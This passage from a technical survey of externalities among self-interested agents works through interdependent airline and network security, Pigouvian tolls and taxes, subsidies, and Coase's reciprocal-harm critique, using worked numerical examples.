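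The example depends on a high risk of contamination. Kunreuther and Heal define $q$ as the probability that an airline transfers a dangerous bag once it has accepted one, but their calculations use $q$ as the overall risk to the other airline. Under their definition, that risk would be only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and an unprotected neighbor would reduce the value of screening only from 100 to 98. At a cost of 95, each airline would then screen whatever the other did, and the bad equilibrium would disappear.

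### Larger groups and tipping

Adding more airlines changes little, because a transferred bag can destroy only one plane. If dangerous bags from an airline that doesn't screen are equally likely to transfer to any other airline, the value of screening when no other airline does rises from 80 with two airlines to about 82 with ten.

Computer networks are different, because a virus that enters through one machine can go on to infect all the others. If nobody else is protected, a computer's own protection is worth

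$$pL(1-q)^{n-1}$$

in a network of $n$ computers. With the same numbers as before, that is 80 for two computers, 13 for ten and 1.4 for twenty. Each additional unprotected machine is another way for the damage to arrive despite the owner's precautions.

Kunreuther and Heal state in Proposition 3 that when one compromised agent can contaminate all the others, protection that costs anything can never be a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the others do). They derive this only in the limit of infinitely many computers. In a network of ten computers, protection that costs less than 13 is worth buying even if nobody else has it.

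The same dependence can also make protection spread from one agent to others. Heal and Kunreuther give an example with three airlines, in which the third is much more likely than the others to pass on a bomb. If nobody screens, screening is worth about 71 to each of the first two airlines, less than the 85 it costs. Once the third airline screens, screening is worth at least 90 to each of them, and both start screening too. A designer may therefore need to persuade only one agent, if that agent poses most of the danger to the others.

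### When others' protection weakens the incentive

With vaccination, by contrast, each person has less reason to get protected as more people around them do. Kunreuther and Heal point out that if everyone else has been vaccinated, I am in no danger of catching the disease and have no reason to get the vaccine. If few others have been vaccinated, I have a strong reason to get it. When the vaccine is cheap and the risk is high, neither universal vaccination nor universal refusal is an equilibrium. Some people get vaccinated and others rely on them, even if all have identical costs and risks.

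When an agent's neighbors protect themselves, its own protection can become worth more or less, depending on what it blocks. *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (Lelarge and Bolot, 2008) compares two extremes. Strong protection, like a perfect vaccine, stops all infection, whether from outside or from a neighbor. It is worth less when neighbors are protected, because they have already removed some of the danger it would block. Weak protection, like an airline screening only its own passengers, stops direct attacks but not contagion. Protected neighbors make it more valuable, because the agent is then less likely to be infected through them despite its own protection.

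Weak protection can lead to heavy losses on a large network. Suppose agents in a random network have ten neighbors on average, infection costs 1,000, and protection costs 5. An unprotected agent has a 1% chance of direct infection, and an infected agent has a 50% chance of passing the infection to each neighbor. If everyone protects, there are no infections and each agent pays 5. If nobody does, Lelarge and Bolot's equations give each agent a 99.3% chance of infection and an expected cost of 993, about 200 times as much. But an agent that protected itself alone would still almost certainly catch the infection from a neighbor. Protection would reduce its expected loss by only 0.07, which is less than the 5 it would pay, so it is an equilibrium for nobody to protect.

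With strong protection, some agents always protect themselves if the price is reasonable, but too few do. Trajanovski, Hayel and colleagues (2014), in *Decentralized Protection Strategies against SIS Epidemics in Networks*, studied this for computer viruses. In an SIS (susceptible-infected-susceptible) epidemic, computers can recover and then catch the virus again. Each computer connects to all the others, and its owner either pays $C$ for complete immunity or pays $H$ times the long-run probability of infection. If $n$ computers remain unprotected, and the epidemic is strong enough to persist, that probability is

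$$v(n) = 1 - \frac{1}{\tau(n-1)},$$

where $\tau$ is the infection rate divided by the recovery rate.

Trajanovski and colleagues prove that the number of unprotected computers in equilibrium is never smaller than at the social optimum. For one of their examples, with 15 computers, $C = 0.4$, $H = 0.5$ and $\tau = 2/3$, the formulas give:

| | Protected | Unprotected | Infection probability if unprotected | Social cost |
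|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 7 | 8 | 79% | 5.94 |
| Social optimum | 12 | 3 | 25% | 5.18 |

In the equilibrium, the owner of an unprotected computer has an expected cost of 0.393, slightly less than the 0.4 they would pay for immunity. If the owner of a protected computer gave up immunity, nine computers would be unprotected and that owner's expected cost would be 0.406. Neither kind of owner would gain by changing, although five more purchases of immunity would lower the total cost.

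The excess cost here is only about 15%, compared with a factor of 200 in the example of weak protection. Trajanovski and colleagues also prove an upper limit on it, which is 20% for these 15 computers and under 3% for 100 computers with the same infection and recovery rates. In a large, fully connected network, the risk is so high that most owners buy immunity for their own sake. Protecting too little can therefore cause a small loss or a very large one, and you can't tell which from the number of protected agents alone.

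Trajanovski and colleagues also tested whether simple learners would find the equilibrium. Each computer starts with some probability of buying protection, observes only its own cost, and gradually favors the choice with the lower cost. In a simulation with 15 computers, the learners settled after a few rounds with 7 protected and 8 unprotected. This was the equilibrium, as intended, but the optimum has 12 protected.

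Lelarge and Bolot found that, at a fixed price, making a security product better at blocking contagion can reduce the share of agents that buy it and so worsen the shortage of protection. They explain that a poor product works only if many agents use it, which gives each agent a reason to buy it. With a better product, some agents can go without it and rely on the others' protection.

It matters which agents protect themselves, as well as how many do. In Leduc and Momot's model, agents know how many neighbors they have but not who those neighbors are. With vaccination, the best-connected agents protect themselves because they face the most exposure. This helps everyone, since they are also the most likely to spread the disease. With the weak kind of airport security, the least-connected airports invest but the hubs don't, because so much of the hubs' risk comes from other airports. Leduc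 and Momot describe this as inefficient because hubs spread failures most easily.

Even when well-connected agents protect themselves, adding connections can make a network more fragile. *Interdependent Security with Strategic Agents and Cascades of Infection* (La, 2015) models large networks where only agents with at least a certain number of neighbors invest in protection. As the average number of neighbors grows, a larger share of agents often invests, yet in some settings a single infection also becomes more likely to spread through much of the network. La suspects that the extra protection leads some fairly well-connected agents to stop investing in their own, and that they then spread the infection further.

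### Learning one's own interest better

The computers in the simulation fell short of the optimum even though they learned their equilibrium quickly, so ignorance did not cause the shortfall. Similarly, Scheid and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that if the polluting firm is a no-regret learner, the welfare loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever the downstream firm does.

The proof counts rounds. Let $R^{\text{up}}(T)$ be the upstream firm's regret after $T$ rounds, meaning the total profit it has given up by not always taking its best action. Let $\Delta^{\text{up}}$ be the gap in profit between its best and second-best actions. Each round in which the firm does something other than its best action costs it at least $\Delta^{\text{up}}$, so there can be at most $R^{\text{up}}(T)/\Delta^{\text{up}}$ such rounds. In every other round, the two firms together lose at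 least some fixed amount $\Delta^{\text{sw}}$ compared with the social optimum. The total welfare loss is therefore at least

$$\Delta^{\text{sw}}\left(T - \frac{R^{\text{up}}(T)}{\Delta^{\text{up}}}\right).$$

For a no-regret learner, $R^{\text{up}}(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$, so the subtracted term matters less and less.

Suppose the polluting firm can make 2, 6 or 10 units, for profits of 18, 42 and 50. Its best profit exceeds its second best by 8, so $\Delta^{\text{up}} = 8$. Making 10 units instead of the socially optimal 6 lowers the two firms' combined profit by 8, so $\Delta^{\text{sw}}$ is also 8. If the polluting firm's regret is 400 after 1,000 rounds, it has made something other than 10 units in at most 400/8 = 50 rounds. The welfare loss is therefore at least 950 × 8 = 7,600, or 7.60 per round. If its regret grows to 4,000 over 100,000 rounds, the loss is at least 7.96 per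 round.

A firm that picked one of the three outputs at random each round, without learning, would do less damage. Its average loss would be (8 + 0 + 8)/3 = 5.33 per round. A firm that learns stops making 6 units, the output with zero loss, because that output doesn't maximize its own profit.

In Scheid and colleagues' model, the downstream firm's actions don't affect the upstream firm's profit, so the injured firm can't retaliate even if the two interact repeatedly. But a no-regret learner can fail to protect others even when retaliation is possible. In any round of the server game, skipping costs A 2 less than protecting if B protects, and 1 less if B skips. A's regret is its actual total cost minus what that cost would have been if A had always skipped and B's moves had stayed the same. Each round in which A protects therefore adds at least 1 to its regret. For A's average regret to approach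 zero, the share of rounds in which it protects must also approach zero, even if B responds by dropping its own filter and both end up with a cost of 4.

So whether reputation can work depends partly on how an agent learns. A Q-learner whose state includes the previous round can learn that skipping now leads to a higher cost later, as the agents in the repeated donation game could. The usual regret measure leaves out that later cost because it treats B's retaliation as if it would have happened anyway.

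## The corrective charge: making an agent pay for harm to others

If the environment doesn't make an agent bear the harm it does to others, a designer can add that harm to the agent's cost. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed such charges in 1920. A short calculation gives the size of the charge.

### From the agent's best response to the social optimum

Let agent $i$ choose how much of something to do, $x_i$, and let the designer charge it $p_i$ per unit. Its shaped cost is $c_i(x) + p_i x_i$. The agent stops where a small step in either direction no longer lowers this cost:

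$$\frac{\partial c_i}{\partial x_i} + p_i = 0.$$

At the social optimum, a small step by any agent leaves the social cost unchanged, so $\partial C/\partial x_i = 0$. The two conditions coincide at the optimum if the charge makes up the difference between them:

$$p_i = \frac{\partial C}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial c_i}{\partial x_i},$$

with both slopes measured at the optimum. The right-hand side is the marginal externality $e_i$. So the right charge per unit is the harm that the agent's last unit does to everyone else, and an agent that looks only at its own shaped cost then has no reason to leave the optimum.

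Each unit the polluting firm makes does 4 of harm to others. If the firm pays a charge of 4 per unit, an extra unit earns it $6 - q$ instead of $10 - q$, and it makes 6 units instead of 10. Because the harm per unit is constant, the designer can set the charge without knowing the firm's production costs or how much it ought to produce.

The calculation uses slopes, so the social cost has to be differentiable. It also needs to be convex (bowl-shaped), because otherwise a large change could lower the cost even where the slope is zero. Maheshwari and colleagues assume a strictly convex social cost and exactly one Nash equilibrium for every set of charges. They prove that if each agent's charge equals its externality at the resulting equilibrium, that equilibrium is the social optimum. The proof also covers an optimum at the edge of what an agent can do, such as staying at home all day. The slope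 need not be zero there, as long as moving away from the edge doesn't lower the cost.

Without convexity, the marginal condition can hold at more than one level of output, including one where the firms earn much less than they could. Suppose the downstream firm would earn 20 in clean conditions, loses 8 for each unit its neighbor makes, and closes when it has nothing left to earn, so the harm can never exceed 20. At 2 units, an extra unit earns the upstream firm 8 and does 8 of harm, so the condition holds, and the two firms earn 22 between them. At 10 units, an extra unit earns nothing and does no harm, so the condition holds there too, but the firms earn 50 between them. A charge of 8 per unit would keep the upstream firm at 2 units, and checking the charge against the marginal harm would not reveal the mistake.

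The designer could avoid this trap by billing the firm for the whole harm at each level of output. After paying, the firm would have 18 − 16 = 2 at 2 units and 50 − 20 = 30 at 10 units, so it would choose 10.

### Pigou's two roads

The standard illustration is a choice between two roads. One always takes 1 hour, and the other takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of the drivers uses it. There are so many drivers that no single one noticeably affects the traffic.

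The second road never takes more than an hour, so without a toll everyone uses it and every trip takes 1 hour. The average time is $x \cdot x + (1-x) \cdot 1$, which is lowest at $x = 1/2$, where it equals 3/4 of an hour. The average trip without a toll therefore takes 4/3 as long as it would at the optimum. Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, shows that in this kind of traffic model, the ratio never exceeds 4/3 on any network if the delay on each road is a straight-line function of its traffic.

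An extra driver slows down everyone already on the road. The harm is the number of drivers there times the rate at which each additional driver raises the travel time. *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) writes the toll for a road $e$ as

$$\tau_e = f_e\,\ell_e'(f_e),$$

where $f_e$ is the traffic on the road at the social optimum and $\ell_e'$ is the slope of its travel time. On the second road, this is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 (counting money in hours). Drivers now use that road until $x + 1/2 = 1$, so they split evenly and the average time falls to 3/4. Martin Beckmann and colleagues proved in 1956 that tolls of this kind always produce the optimal traffic flow in such models, according to Colini-Baldeschi, Klimm and Scarsini (2017), in *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls*.

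It matters that the formula uses traffic at the optimum. Without a toll, everyone is on the second road, and the marginal harm there is 1. If the designer measures this harm and fixes the toll at 1, the road empties and the average time is back to an hour:

| Toll on second road | Share using it | Average time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 13/16 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 13/16 |
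| 1 | 0 | 1 |

A designer can also let the toll vary with current traffic. Here it would equal $x$, and drivers would settle where $x + x = 1$, again an even split.

The table also shows that a rough charge can remove most of the loss. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues consider a designer who expects a quarter of the actual traffic and so sets the toll at 1/4. This is half the correct toll, but it removes three quarters of the loss. Similarly, a charge of 2 on the polluting firm would lead it to make 8 units and would cut the loss from 8 to 2. This happens because the loss grows with the square of the gap between the private incentive and the social one, as *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains in its analysis of a tax on automating tasks. Halving the gap therefore leaves a quarter of the loss.

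The drivers are no better off under the toll, however. Those on the first road still spend an hour, and those on the second spend half an hour and pay a toll equivalent to another half hour, so everyone's shaped cost is still 1. The gain is the revenue, which averages 1/4 per driver, and drivers benefit only if someone returns it to them. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2003), in *Pricing Networks with Selfish Routing*, stress that the usual guarantee depends on returning the revenue. If the charge were a waste, such as an artificial delay, the two-road toll would achieve nothing. With a learning program, the charge may be only a number that an engineer adds to its cost signal, so there is no money to return.

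### Harm to others, not the fall in total welfare

When agents choose between separate actions, the designer subtracts instead of differentiating. This makes it easy to subtract the wrong things. In the prisoner's dilemma, as in the server game, an agent that defects against a cooperator gains 2 and does 3 of harm, so the total reward falls by only 1, from 6 to 5. Here is what an agent earns under a fixed charge of each size for defecting:

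| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect, no charge | 5 | 1 |
| Defect, charged 3 (harm to partner) | 2 | −2 |
| Defect, charged 1 (fall in total) | 4 | 0 |

Under the charge of 3, an agent does better by cooperating, whatever its partner does. If the charge is only 1, the agent still does better by defecting against a cooperator, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium.

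To see why, call the agent's gain from defecting $g$ and the harm to its partner $h$. The total falls by $h - g$. An agent that pays $h$ is left with $g - h$, which is negative whenever defecting lowers the total. An agent that pays only $h - g$ is left with

$$g - (h - g) = 2g - h,$$

so the charge deters it only if the harm is more than twice its gain. The agent's gain counts twice, once in its own reward and once as a discount on the charge. The polluting firm would respond in the same way. If it had to pay for the fall in the two firms' combined profit, it would make 8 units, as if each unit did only 2 of harm.

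Hua and colleagues make this mistake in their definition of the optimal tax. Their introduction to the economics correctly ties the tax to a firm's effect on others, but their formula for learning agents sets the tax $F_i$ equal to their measure of externality, the fall in everyone's total reward. The formula also adds $F_i$ to the agent's reward instead of subtracting it. The total can't exceed its optimal value, so $F_i$ is never negative. As printed, the formula therefore rewards agents for departing from the optimum, and a lone defector in the table would earn 5 + 1 = 6. The plus sign may be a slip, because the paper describes $F_i$ as a tax. But reversing it gives the charge of 1, which isn't enough. Although Hua and colleagues state that their tax makes cooperation the dominant strategy in a prisoner's dilemma, even with the sign reversed this is true only if the harm is more than twice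 the gain.

Their experiments don't depend on this formula, because a central "tax planner" learns the tax and allowance rates by trying to raise the total reward. Their appendix also gives a better test of a charge, which is whether any deviation earns an agent less than its optimal action once the charge is paid. In the prisoner's dilemma, any fixed charge above 2 passes this test. A charge between 1 and 2 leaves one agent defecting against a cooperator, and a charge below 1 changes nothing. So a charge that is too small can fail completely here, whereas half the correct toll removed most of the loss on the two roads.

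Total welfare does work if it replaces the agent's reward. *ARMS* (2026) distinguishes shaping that adds a term to the original reward from shaping that replaces it. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* tests a replacement called the "Wonderful Life" reward, which is the total reward minus what the total would have been without the agent's action. The agent can't influence the subtracted part, so it does best by maximizing the total. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would cooperate, because a total of 6 is more than 5.

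Adding the correct charge gives an agent the same incentive as replacing its reward with the total reward, since its own reward plus its effect on others changes exactly as the total does. The designer can set the charge knowing only the harm to everyone else, but has to know what the agent itself gains in order to replace its reward.

### A penalty that nobody pays

Liu applies the remedy to the epidemic model, in which one infected agent goes out and three healthy agents stay at home to avoid it. The shaped cost for one day is

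$$\tilde{l}_i = x_i' + \alpha \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{u_i - 1}\right) + x_i\,q(u_i).$$

The first two terms are the private cost from before, which covers infection the next day and the burden of inactivity. In the new term, $x_i$ is 1 if the agent is already infected and 0 if healthy, so only infected agents face the penalty $q$. The penalty rises with the agent's activity level $u_i$, and in the four-agent example Liu sets $q(u) = u$.

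With $\alpha = 1$, the infected agent stays at home because its shaped cost there is 1.37, compared with 1.64 at an activity level of one half and 2 at full activity. The healthy agents no longer risk infection, so they go out as much as they like and have a cost of 0. The social cost falls from $1 + 3\alpha/e$ (2.10) to $1 + \alpha/e$ (1.37), which is the social optimum.

Apart from the constant 1 for being infected, these are the costs a healthy agent faced before the change, when it risked infection with probability $u$. Under the penalty, the infected agent faces the trade-off its activity used to impose on the healthy agents, and it makes the same choice they did. Liu's condition that $\alpha$ be below 2 is enough in both cases. For $m$ infected agents, Liu suggests a penalty of $1 - (1-u)^m$, the probability that a healthy agent with activity level $u$ would catch the disease if all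 the infected agents were fully active.

The infected agent never incurs the penalty in equilibrium, because $q(0) = 0$, so its cost of 1.37 is entirely private. On the two roads, half the drivers pay the toll every day, because the optimum still includes some congestion. The revenue a charge raises therefore does not reliably show whether the charge is working.

Liu's penalty is smaller than the harm it is meant to represent. If all three healthy agents are out, an infected agent with activity level $u$ infects each of them with probability $u$, so the expected harm is $3u$. But the penalty only has to outweigh the burden of staying at home, and with $\alpha = 1$, any penalty above about $0.48u$ would do so.

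The model doesn't meet the conditions for the marginal calculation either. Its meeting probability, $\min(u_i, u_j)$, has a kink where two agents are equally active, and the burden of inactivity isn't convex. The penalty works anyway because it makes staying at home better than every other activity level, not just nearby ones. It also applies whether or not anyone else is out. A penalty for actual infections would have been zero in the original equilibrium, where all the healthy agents were at home, so it would have given the infected agent no reason to change.

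### Taxes and subsidies

A designer can give an agent the same incentive by paying it to do less harm. Suppose the polluting firm receives 4 for each unit by which its output falls short of 10. Making another unit then costs it 4 in lost subsidy, just as it would cost 4 in tax, so it again stops at 6 units. The bills are very different:

| | Upstream firm's profit | Neighbor's loss | Designer's balance | Sum |
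|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 50 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Tax of 4 per unit | 18 | 24 | +24 | 18 |
| Subsidy of 4 per unit below 10 | 58 | 24 | −16 | 18 |

The upstream firm's profit is 40 higher under the subsidy than under the tax at every level of output, so the difference doesn't affect how much an operating firm produces, but it can affect whether the firm operates at all. Suppose the firm had fixed costs of 45. Even at the level of output best for society, keeping it open would leave society 27 worse off than closing it. The firm would lose 27 under the tax and shut down, but it would earn 13 under a subsidy paid only to operating firms and stay open.

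A subsidy can also be expensive where a penalty that fully deters harm would involve no payment, because the designer has to pay the subsidy whenever it works. If the designer paid Liu's infected agent $1 - u$ instead of charging it $u$, the agent would still stay at home, but the designer would owe it 1 every day.

Refunding a tax can reduce what agents pay overall without weakening the incentive. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, the tax leaves each firm with the profit it would earn if the firms cooperated, minus its tax bill, and a lump-sum rebate restores the full cooperative profit. But an agent's rebate must not depend on what that agent pays, which is harder to arrange with two servers than with thousands of drivers. Suppose each server pays 3 for dropping its filter, and the designer splits the revenue equally between them. If only A drops its filter, it pays 3 and gets 1.5 back, for a net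 cost of 1.5. Protecting costs 2, so A drops the filter. Giving A's entire payment to B would prevent this.

Subsidies can also change what a learning agent does. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) describes a simulation in which a Q-learner's own reward depends only on reaching a goal quickly, while the pollution it causes builds up and harms another party. Without a subsidy, the agent ignored the pollution. With a simple subsidy, it increasingly chose a cleaner detour early in each episode. The simulation leaves the payments out of social welfare because one party receives what the other pays.

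*The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Tolls in Congestion Games* (Ferguson, Brown and Marden, 2021) compares tolls and subsidies on road networks. In one example with five roads, self-interested drivers have a total travel time of 1, compared with 0.683 at the optimum. Either a toll or a subsidy achieves the optimum. Each road's cost to drivers under the subsidy is exactly a third of its cost under the toll, so drivers rank their routes in the same order under both.

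Tolls and subsidies differ once their size is limited. Ferguson and colleagues cap the payment on each road at a fixed fraction of its travel time and prove that, if all drivers respond alike, the best subsidy guarantees better results than the best toll. This may be because a capped subsidy can change the roads' relative costs more than a capped toll can. With a cap of one half and two equally slow roads, a toll on one can make it at most 1.5 times as costly as the other, while a subsidy on one can make the other twice as costly.

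The advantage can reverse if drivers value money differently and the designer doesn't know by how much. Ferguson and colleagues find that this uncertainty hurts subsidies more than comparable tolls. Uncapped tolls can effectively eliminate the problem, because a large enough toll outweighs differences in travel time even for drivers who care little about money. Subsidies can't always eliminate it, however large they are.

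## When the right charge still leaves a bad outcome

An agent that pays for all the harm it does to others has no reason to leave the social optimum. But a group of agents may never reach that optimum, and sometimes the agents that cause the harm are not the ones that should change their behavior. Both problems can arise in Liu's epidemic model. The two-airline game is different because a charge far smaller than the harm is enough. The calculations below are new but use the models' published equations.

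### A charge that starts at zero

Suppose the designer replaces Liu's penalty with one equal to the harm the infected agent causes, given what the other agents are currently doing. At activity level $u$, the infected agent's penalty is then $3u$ if the three healthy agents are out and zero if they are at home.

Because the healthy agents start at home, the charge is zero and the bad equilibrium persists. With $\alpha = 1$, the social cost remains 2.10, compared with 1.37 at the optimum.

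The charge does make the optimum an equilibrium. If the group reached it, the infected agent would pay 3 to go out fully and save only 0.37, so it would stay at home, whereas without the charge it would go out. The bad equilibrium remains, though, so the agents face a coordination problem like the choice between two message formats.

A fixed price removes the bad equilibrium. At the optimum, each unit of the infected agent's activity would cause a harm of 3. If the designer charges 3 per unit whether or not anyone else is out, the infected agent does best by staying home, whatever the others do. The healthy agents can then go out, leaving the optimum as the only equilibrium.

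The two charges differ because the social cost isn't convex. If it were, an outcome halfway between two others could never cost more than their average. Halfway between the bad equilibrium and the optimum, all four agents have an activity level of one half, and the social cost is

$$1 + 4e^{-2} + 3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 3.04.$$

The average of the two ends is only 1.74. To get from one to the other, the group has to pass through a worse outcome, or several agents have to move at the same time. Even agents that cared only about the social cost could get stuck here. If the infected agent alone went home, the social cost would rise from 2.10 to 2.47, and if one healthy agent alone went out, it would rise to 2.74.

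Maheshwari and colleagues make assumptions that rule out this situation. Without those assumptions, a designer who starts with no charge and keeps adjusting it toward the currently observed harm could leave it at zero forever.

A toll that varied with current traffic led drivers to the optimum on Pigou's two roads. *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (Fujishima, 2025) shows that such a toll can fail if some drivers value their time more than others. Suppose there are two identical roads, and a trip on either takes as many hours as the share of drivers using it. A quarter of the drivers value an hour at 9 and the rest value it at 1. At the optimum, the drivers who value their time more have one road to themselves, and the average cost per driver is 1.125.

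If both groups instead split evenly between the roads, every trip takes half an hour and the average cost is 1.5. An extra driver does the same harm on either road, so the tolls are also equal and nobody gains by switching. Fujishima's analysis implies that this state is a saddle point, where some disturbances die out while others grow and move the drivers away from it.

Tolls fixed at the harm done at the optimum (2.25 on the fast road and 0.75 on the other) leave the optimum as the only equilibrium. Fujishima proposes a more flexible version for a planner who can count the cars on each road but can't tell which drivers are in a hurry. The planner sets the tolls as if each road already had the mix of drivers it would have at the optimum. For two groups of drivers on a simple network, Fujishima proves that drivers who gradually shift toward cheaper routes reach the optimum under these tolls.

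Both remedies require the designer to know the optimum. Sandholm (2005), in *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation*, defends charging for current harm because a designer who doesn't know the agents' preferences can't work out the optimum. In Sandholm's model, agents reconsider their actions one at a time. They usually choose the best available action but sometimes make mistakes, and mistakes that lose them more payoff are rarer. Sandholm proves that if mistakes are rare enough, the agents spend the vast majority of their time at the optimum in the long run, even if the charge leaves other equilibria in place.

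Sandholm's proof covers agents that differ only in their personal preferences, but the argument carries over to Liu's game if each agent chooses only between going out and staying at home. The agents can escape the bad equilibrium after a single mistake, in which the infected agent stays at home at an extra cost of 0.37, if a healthy agent goes out before the infected agent changes back. The infected agent would then do harm by going out, so the charge keeps it at home. A return to the bad equilibrium would most likely require all three healthy agents to go home by mistake. Under Sandholm's formula for mistakes, with a noise level of 0.1, the agents would spend about 1,570 times as long at the optimum as at the bad equilibrium.

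This depends heavily on the agents taking turns. In Liu's model, they all choose at the same time each day. Suppose the infected agent stays at home by mistake on Monday, when the healthy agents are at home too. On Tuesday, each agent responds to what the others did on Monday, so the healthy agents see no risk of infection, the infected agent sees nobody to infect, and they all go out. All three healthy agents catch the disease, and nobody in this model recovers. A designer who knows the optimum would do better to charge the fixed price from the start.

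### When the injured party should move

In Liu's model, either an infected or an uninfected agent can prevent an infection by staying at home, at a cost of 0.37 per agent (with $\alpha = 1$). The total cost is therefore lowest when the smaller group stays at home, whether or not its members are infected.

Without a penalty, the healthy agents stay at home. With Liu's penalty, the infected agents do. These are the social costs for four agents:

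| Infected agents | No penalty | Liu's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| 3 | 3.37 | 4.10 |

With three infected agents, the penalty keeps all three at home to protect one other agent. The equilibrium without a penalty was already optimal. The penalty's outcome is even slightly worse than letting everyone go out, which would cost 4.00, because isolating the three infected agents costs 1.10 and prevents only one infection, which would cost 1.

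In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) objected to Pigou's approach on the grounds that harm is reciprocal, because protecting the victim harms the other party. If a confectioner's machinery disturbs a doctor next door, stopping the machinery helps the doctor but harms the confectioner. Economists usually asked how to restrain whoever causes the harm, but Coase argued that the problem is "to avoid the more serious harm."

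Coase's example of a tax has the same structure as the case of three infected agents. Smoke from a factory does $100 of damage a year. The factory could prevent it with a device that costs $90 a year, or the residents could avoid it for $40, for instance by moving away. If the factory has to pay a $100 tax for the smoke, it installs the device. This costs $10 less than the damage, but $50 more than if the residents had avoided the smoke themselves.

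A designer can meet this objection by making the charge depend on the state. In Liu's model, the designer could switch the penalty off once more than half of the agents are infected. Liu's suggested formula for several infected agents, $1-(1-u)^m$, instead raises the penalty as more agents are infected, even though the case for keeping infected agents at home becomes weaker. At an activity level of 0.1, the penalty is 0.10 with one infected agent and 0.27 with three.

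Coase concedes that a tax would avoid the error if it equaled the fall in the value of production instead of the damage. In the factory example, this fall is $40, because the residents would move rather than suffer $100 of damage. The factory would then pay the tax and keep emitting smoke, which is the better outcome.

The same rule works in Liu's model if each agent either goes out or stays at home. Staying at home costs an agent 0.37. One infected agent that goes out keeps three healthy agents at home, at a total cost of 1.10. If it is charged that amount, it stays at home because that costs less. Three infected agents that go out keep only one healthy agent at home, at a cost of 0.37. Each is charged a third of that, about 0.12, which is less than the cost of staying at home, so they pay it and go out.

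The designer has to know what it would cost the victims to protect themselves, and Coase could not imagine how anyone would collect the necessary data. In Liu's model this is easy, because all agents have the same known cost of staying at home. But the residents around a factory would have different moving costs, which only they might know.

Coase also considers a second tax, on the residents, equal to what the factory spends to protect them. Residents who faced a $90 tax for staying would spend $40 to move instead. But this works only if the factory's tax ends once they have gone. If the designer charged Liu's one healthy agent 1.10 for going out and kept the penalty on the three infected agents, all four would stay at home, and the social cost would rise to 4.47, the highest so far.

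Charging only the party that causes the harm can also attract more victims. Coase points out that a tax on a factory's smoke damage rises as more people settle nearby, and that newcomers don't consider the cost they impose on the factory. The tax may therefore lead to too little smoke and too many people near the factory, the reverse of what may happen without it.

### The smallest tax that works

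For the two airlines, a designer can achieve the optimum by charging much less than the full harm. If A doesn't screen its luggage, B's expected cost rises by 200 if B screens and by 180 if B doesn't, so a charge for the full harm would be between 180 and 200. Kunreuther and Heal ask what smallest tax would lead an airline to screen even if no other airline does.

Let $X$ be an airline's expected loss from other airlines' bags if it screens its own and none of the others do. An airline that screens has an expected cost of $c + X$. An airline that doesn't screen, and pays a tax $t$, has an expected cost of $pL + (1-p)X + t$. The factor $1-p$ is there because a second bomb does no further damage. Screening is cheaper if

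$$t > c - p(L - X).$$

With two airlines, $X$ is 200, so any tax above 95 − 0.1 × 800 = 15 removes the equilibrium in which neither airline screens. An airline already gains 80 from screening in the worst case, so the tax only has to cover the rest of the 95 that screening costs.

The tax can also be temporary, because neither airline gains by stopping once both screen. This changes if screening costs more than 100:

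| Cost of screening | Tax that gets both airlines to screen | Tax that keeps them screening |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 15 | 0 |
| 150 | 70 | 50 |
| 250 | 170 | 150 |

If screening costs 95, the designer needs to tax only one of the two airlines. The taxed airline screens regardless of what the other does, and the other then saves 5 by screening too. Heal and Kunreuther note that if one of several identical agents can tip the rest this way, any of them can.

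Adding more airlines makes tipping harder. With ten airlines and the other numbers unchanged, a tax of just over 13 leads an airline to screen even when no other airline does. But an untaxed airline is sure to screen only if at least seven of the other nine do, so the designer would have to tax seven of the ten.

Kunreuther and Heal misprint a figure in their own ten-airline example. Their formula is

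$$X = \left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{q}{9}\right)^{9}\right]L,$$

which is about 183 when $q = 0.2$ and $L = 1000$. They print 18.4 in one place and 18.6 in another. These are close to $pX$, or 18.3, which is how much the other airlines' failure to screen reduces the value of an airline's own screening. Their conclusions survive, because they put that value at 81.6 and 81.4 when it should be 81.7. But someone who put 18.4 into their formula for the tax would get 98.2 instead, and would wrongly conclude that airlines with a screening cost of 95 don't need a tax.

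The disadvantage of the minimum tax is that the designer has to know what screening costs. If it costs 120 and the designer thinks it costs 95, a tax of 16 has no effect, because the airlines need a tax above 40. The designer can set a fixed charge of 180, the lower estimate of the harm, without knowing the screening cost. This charge leads both airlines to screen if the cost is below 260, whatever each expects the other to do, and never makes them screen if the cost is above 280, where screening is no longer worthwhile for society. An arbitrary high tax could make them screen even then. For example, a tax of 300 would make them screen at a cost of 350.

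### Partial concern for others

A small charge is enough for the airlines, and a larger one would usually do no damage. In *On the Windfall and Price of Friendship*, Meier, Pignolet and colleagues (2011) used a model of computer viruses to test whether making agents count more of the harm they do always helps.

Each computer's owner can buy protection at a price $C$. A virus then starts at one random computer. If that computer is unprotected, the virus infects it and spreads through every chain of unprotected computers connected to it. Owners count their own cost plus a fraction $F$ of the costs of their direct neighbors, whom the paper calls friends. A designer could create the same incentives by charging each owner for a fraction $F$ of the harm to those neighbors.

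Meier and colleagues prove that this concern never makes the worst equilibrium worse than it would be among purely selfish owners. But they also prove that more concern can be worse than less. Their example is a network shaped like a star, in which every outer computer connects only to the center. For a star of ten computers, with a loss of 10 from infection and protection priced at 3.25, their conditions give:

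| Weight on neighbors' costs | Unprotected computers in the worst equilibrium | Social cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Center and two outer computers | 31.75 |
| 1/8 | All nine outer computers | 12.25 |
| 3/4 | Center and one outer computer | 30 |

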